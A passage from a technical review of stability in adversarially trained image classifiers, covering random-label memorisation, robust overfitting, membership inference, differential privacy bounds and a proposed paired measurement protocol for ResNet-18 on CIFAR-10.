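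A model trained with TRADES has a robust accuracy of almost 100% on an image with a random label if that image was in its training set and at most 10% otherwise, an average difference of about 0.9. If the loss counts robust errors, the uniform stability of TRADES is therefore at least about 0.9, and no correct bound that covers all datasets can be lower. PGD training failed to converge, so it gives no such estimate.

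Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to abrupt changes in the gradient. They derived the same jump of up to 2L_zε as in the approximate smoothness lemma. They also measured how the gradient changed as they moved the parameters slightly from their initial values in a random direction. The gradient of the PGD training loss changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and the ordinary loss changed more gradually. During PGD training, the gradients on the same images were also less similar from one epoch to the next. Training on random labels succeeded when Dong and colleagues started with the ordinary loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial one.

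These measurements support the claim that the attack makes gradients jump. But TRADES had the steadier gradients, which allowed it to memorise every random label. Smoother optimisation can make a network more sensitive to individual examples by helping it fit them, so reducing the kinks does not necessarily reduce the generalisation gap.

Dong and colleagues instead attribute robust overfitting to models memorising noisy labels. A fully confident label may no longer suit an attacked image that lies close to the boundary between two classes. They added a penalty that discourages overconfident predictions, which largely eliminated robust overfitting on several datasets and architectures. This result is consistent with their explanation, but the penalty also makes the training images harder to fit closely, which could reduce overfitting even if noisy labels were not the cause.

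### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model tries to find out whether a particular example was in its training set. The attack works only if the model behaves differently on its training examples than on new ones, so the attack's success is an indirect measure of sensitivity. Unlike computing a memorisation score, the attack requires no retraining.

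The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the network classifies the example correctly. With equal numbers of training and test examples, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

Suppose an attacker is shown equal numbers of training and test images and guesses that an image was used in training whenever the network classifies it correctly. For an ordinary network with a 5-point gap between training and test accuracy, the attacker would be right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The attacker can also perturb each image first and check whether the network still classifies it correctly. This attack would be right 75.7% of the time against the standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Cheng and colleagues, which have a robust gap of 51.4 points, but only 53.7% of the time against their Free-8 networks, which have a gap of 7.4 points.

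Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) compared robust networks with ordinary ones, and their results suggested that adversarial training creates privacy risks. He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, studied how the risk changes with the perturbation radius. They trained a large network, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at eleven L∞ radii from 0 to 10/255 and thirteen L2 radii from 0 to 300/255. Their attack classifies an example as a member of the training set when the network's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold that maximized the attack's accuracy.

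"Robustified intensity" is the largest gradient in adversarial training divided by the largest gradient in ordinary training, combined over the training run. It rose with the perturbation radius. The accuracy of the membership attack and the gap between training and test accuracy both rose with robustified intensity, on both datasets and for both kinds of perturbation.

Training each network took 80,000 steps, or about 205 passes through the data, which is long enough for robust overfitting. Part of the privacy risk may therefore come from training too long, and early stopping might remove that part. The two trends are not independent evidence, because a larger gap makes membership inference easier almost by definition. An attack that does little better than chance on average can still succeed on a few unusual images, so a low average score is not evidence of worst-case stability.

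### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that nobody can learn much about any one training example from the trained model. It concerns neighbouring datasets, like uniform stability, but it limits the change in the probability of every possible outcome. An algorithm A has this property with parameters κ and ω if

P[A(S) ∈ B] ≤ e^κ · P[A(S′) ∈ B] + ω

for all neighbouring S and S′ and every set B of parameter vectors. (The usual symbols are ε and δ, but ε is the perturbation radius here.) When κ and ω are close to zero, the two datasets lead to almost the same distribution over trained models.

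Uniform stability follows from this in three steps. Assume that the loss lies between 0 and M.

1. Fix a test point z and a number t, and let B be the set of all parameter vectors whose loss on z exceeds t. The definition then bounds the probability that a model trained on S has a loss above t.
2. The expected loss is the integral of this probability over t from 0 to M. Integrating both sides gives E[h(A(S); z)] ≤ e^κ · E[h(A(S′); z)] + Mω.
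3. Rearranging, and using the fact that no expected loss exceeds M, gives a uniform stability of at most M(1 − e^(−κ) + ωe^(−κ)).

With ω negligible, the bound is 0.095M for κ = 0.1 and 0.63M for κ = 1. It is useful only for small κ.

A stable algorithm is not necessarily differentially private. A program that returns the average of n numbers between 0 and 1 is very stable, since replacing one number changes the result by at most 1/n. But the program uses no randomness, so anyone who knows the average and the other n − 1 numbers can calculate the last one. Differential privacy requires enough randomness to hide the effect of replacing one data point. Its guarantee covers every loss function and every attack on the finished model, because further processing of the model can't reveal more about the data.

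Training and test accuracy give a lower bound on κ. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, standard adversarial training left 4.9% of the attacked training images and 56.3% of the attacked test images misclassified. On average, the network is therefore about 11.5 times as likely to misclassify an attacked image it was not trained on as one it was. With ω negligible, e^κ must be at least 11.5, so κ must be at least 2.4, and the resulting stability bound is no better than 0.91M. Ordinary training does no better. For example, a network that misclassifies one training image in 1,000 and one test image in 20 requires a κ of at least 3.9.

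He and colleagues nevertheless prove a privacy guarantee for adversarial training in which κ is proportional to robustified intensity. From it they derive a bound of order √(log n)/n on the expected generalisation gap and, using Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 result, a high-probability bound of order 1/√n. They conclude that making a model more robust worsens both its privacy and its generalisation.

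The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the random choice of batches already makes the gradient follow a Laplace distribution, a bell-like shape with a sharp peak, centred on the gradient of the full training set. This is unusual because differentially private training normally limits the size of each example's gradient and then adds noise deliberately, whereas they add none. They support the assumption with histograms of ten million gradient components each, which do look similar to a Laplace distribution.

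The histograms come from ordinary training, and a similar overall shape is not enough for privacy, which depends on every possible output. With fixed initial weights and a deterministic attack, only finitely many batches are possible at each step. A batch containing the replaced image will usually produce a gradient that no batch from the other dataset can match, which reveals the image's presence. The theorem therefore describes an idealised algorithm with Laplace noise, not standard adversarial training.

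The theorem's rate in n also assumes a fixed number of steps, T. Because κ grows in proportion to √T, it falls only as √(log n/n) when the number of passes through the data is fixed instead. The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss of privacy, so a rise in that limit with robustness doesn't prove that the actual loss rises too. The evidence that the actual loss rises comes from the membership attacks.

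### Averaging over noisy datasets

One can also try to stabilise an unstable algorithm, rather than measure it, without using its internal details. In *Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization*, Wang and Wang (2026) make many noisy copies of the dataset, run the algorithm on each copy and average the outputs. If they know how the data were generated, they choose noise to suit, such as Gaussian noise for Gaussian data. Otherwise they generate the copies with a diffusion model. Xing and colleagues instead inject noise within a single training run.

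Wang and Wang tested the method by removing one of 2,000 simulated examples, each with 200 features that had a standard deviation of 1. They used a neural network with one hidden layer and averaged over 1,000 noisy copies. Averaging made the predictions less sensitive to the removal when the noise had a standard deviation below 2.7, and more sensitive above that. Within the range tested, less noise always gave more stability, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from averaging many networks and not from the noise.

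The guarantee is weaker than uniform stability. It limits the probability that removing a training example changes the prediction by more than s, averaged over all training examples, so a few examples may still have a large influence. For outputs between 0 and 1, one corollary establishes stability if s times the permitted probability is at least 1. Both factors would then have to be 1, and any algorithm meets that standard because two such outputs can't differ by more than 1.

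The experiments did not involve adversarial training. With adversarial training, 1,000 noisy copies would require 1,000 full training runs. An attacker would then face a model that averages 1,000 networks, and nobody could infer its robustness from the robustness of each network.

### A measurement protocol

A paired experiment on adversarial training could follow these steps. The numbers suit a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

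1. **Training.** Fix the architecture, step sizes, radius and number of epochs in advance. Save each network at several epochs, including some before robust overfitting begins.
2. **Replacements.** Replace 60 training images chosen at random and another 20 chosen because they are likely to matter, such as mislabelled or unusual ones. Draw the new images from a reserve that no run trains on otherwise. Report the two groups separately. If the changes are measured in the same way each time, the largest among the 60 random replacements exceeds at least 95% of all such changes, with 95% confidence.
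3. **Seeds.** Use three seeds for every replacement, and share the initial weights, image order, augmentation and PGD starting points within each pair. One unmodified run per seed can serve all 80 replacements, so this takes 243 runs.
4. **Controls.** Repeat the three unmodified runs with nothing changed to measure the effect of rounding errors. Compare the unmodified runs with one another to see how far apart different seeds leave the networks.
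5. **Confirmation.** Take the five replacements with the largest effects and measure them again with 20 new seeds, which adds 120 runs. Use only the new runs to estimate the size of these effects.
6. **Evaluation.** Attack every network separately, with a stronger attack than the one used in training. Record the change in adversarial loss on the removed image, the inserted image and the whole test set, both with its sign and as an absolute value. Changes with opposite signs cancel in the generalisation gap but not in a measure of sensitivity.
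7. **Comparison.** Repeat the experiment at ε = 0 and at two or more positive radii. Compare networks at equal training loss as well as at equal epochs, since a network that has hardly fitted its data will always look stable.
8. **Reporting.** Give the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum of the changes in loss, with the variation between seeds. Add training and test accuracy, and the parameter distance for each layer divided by the size of that layer's parameters. Describe the maximum as a lower estimate of uniform stability, never as a bound.

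At 100 minutes per run, the 366 runs at one radius would take about 25 days on a single machine, before the evaluation attacks.
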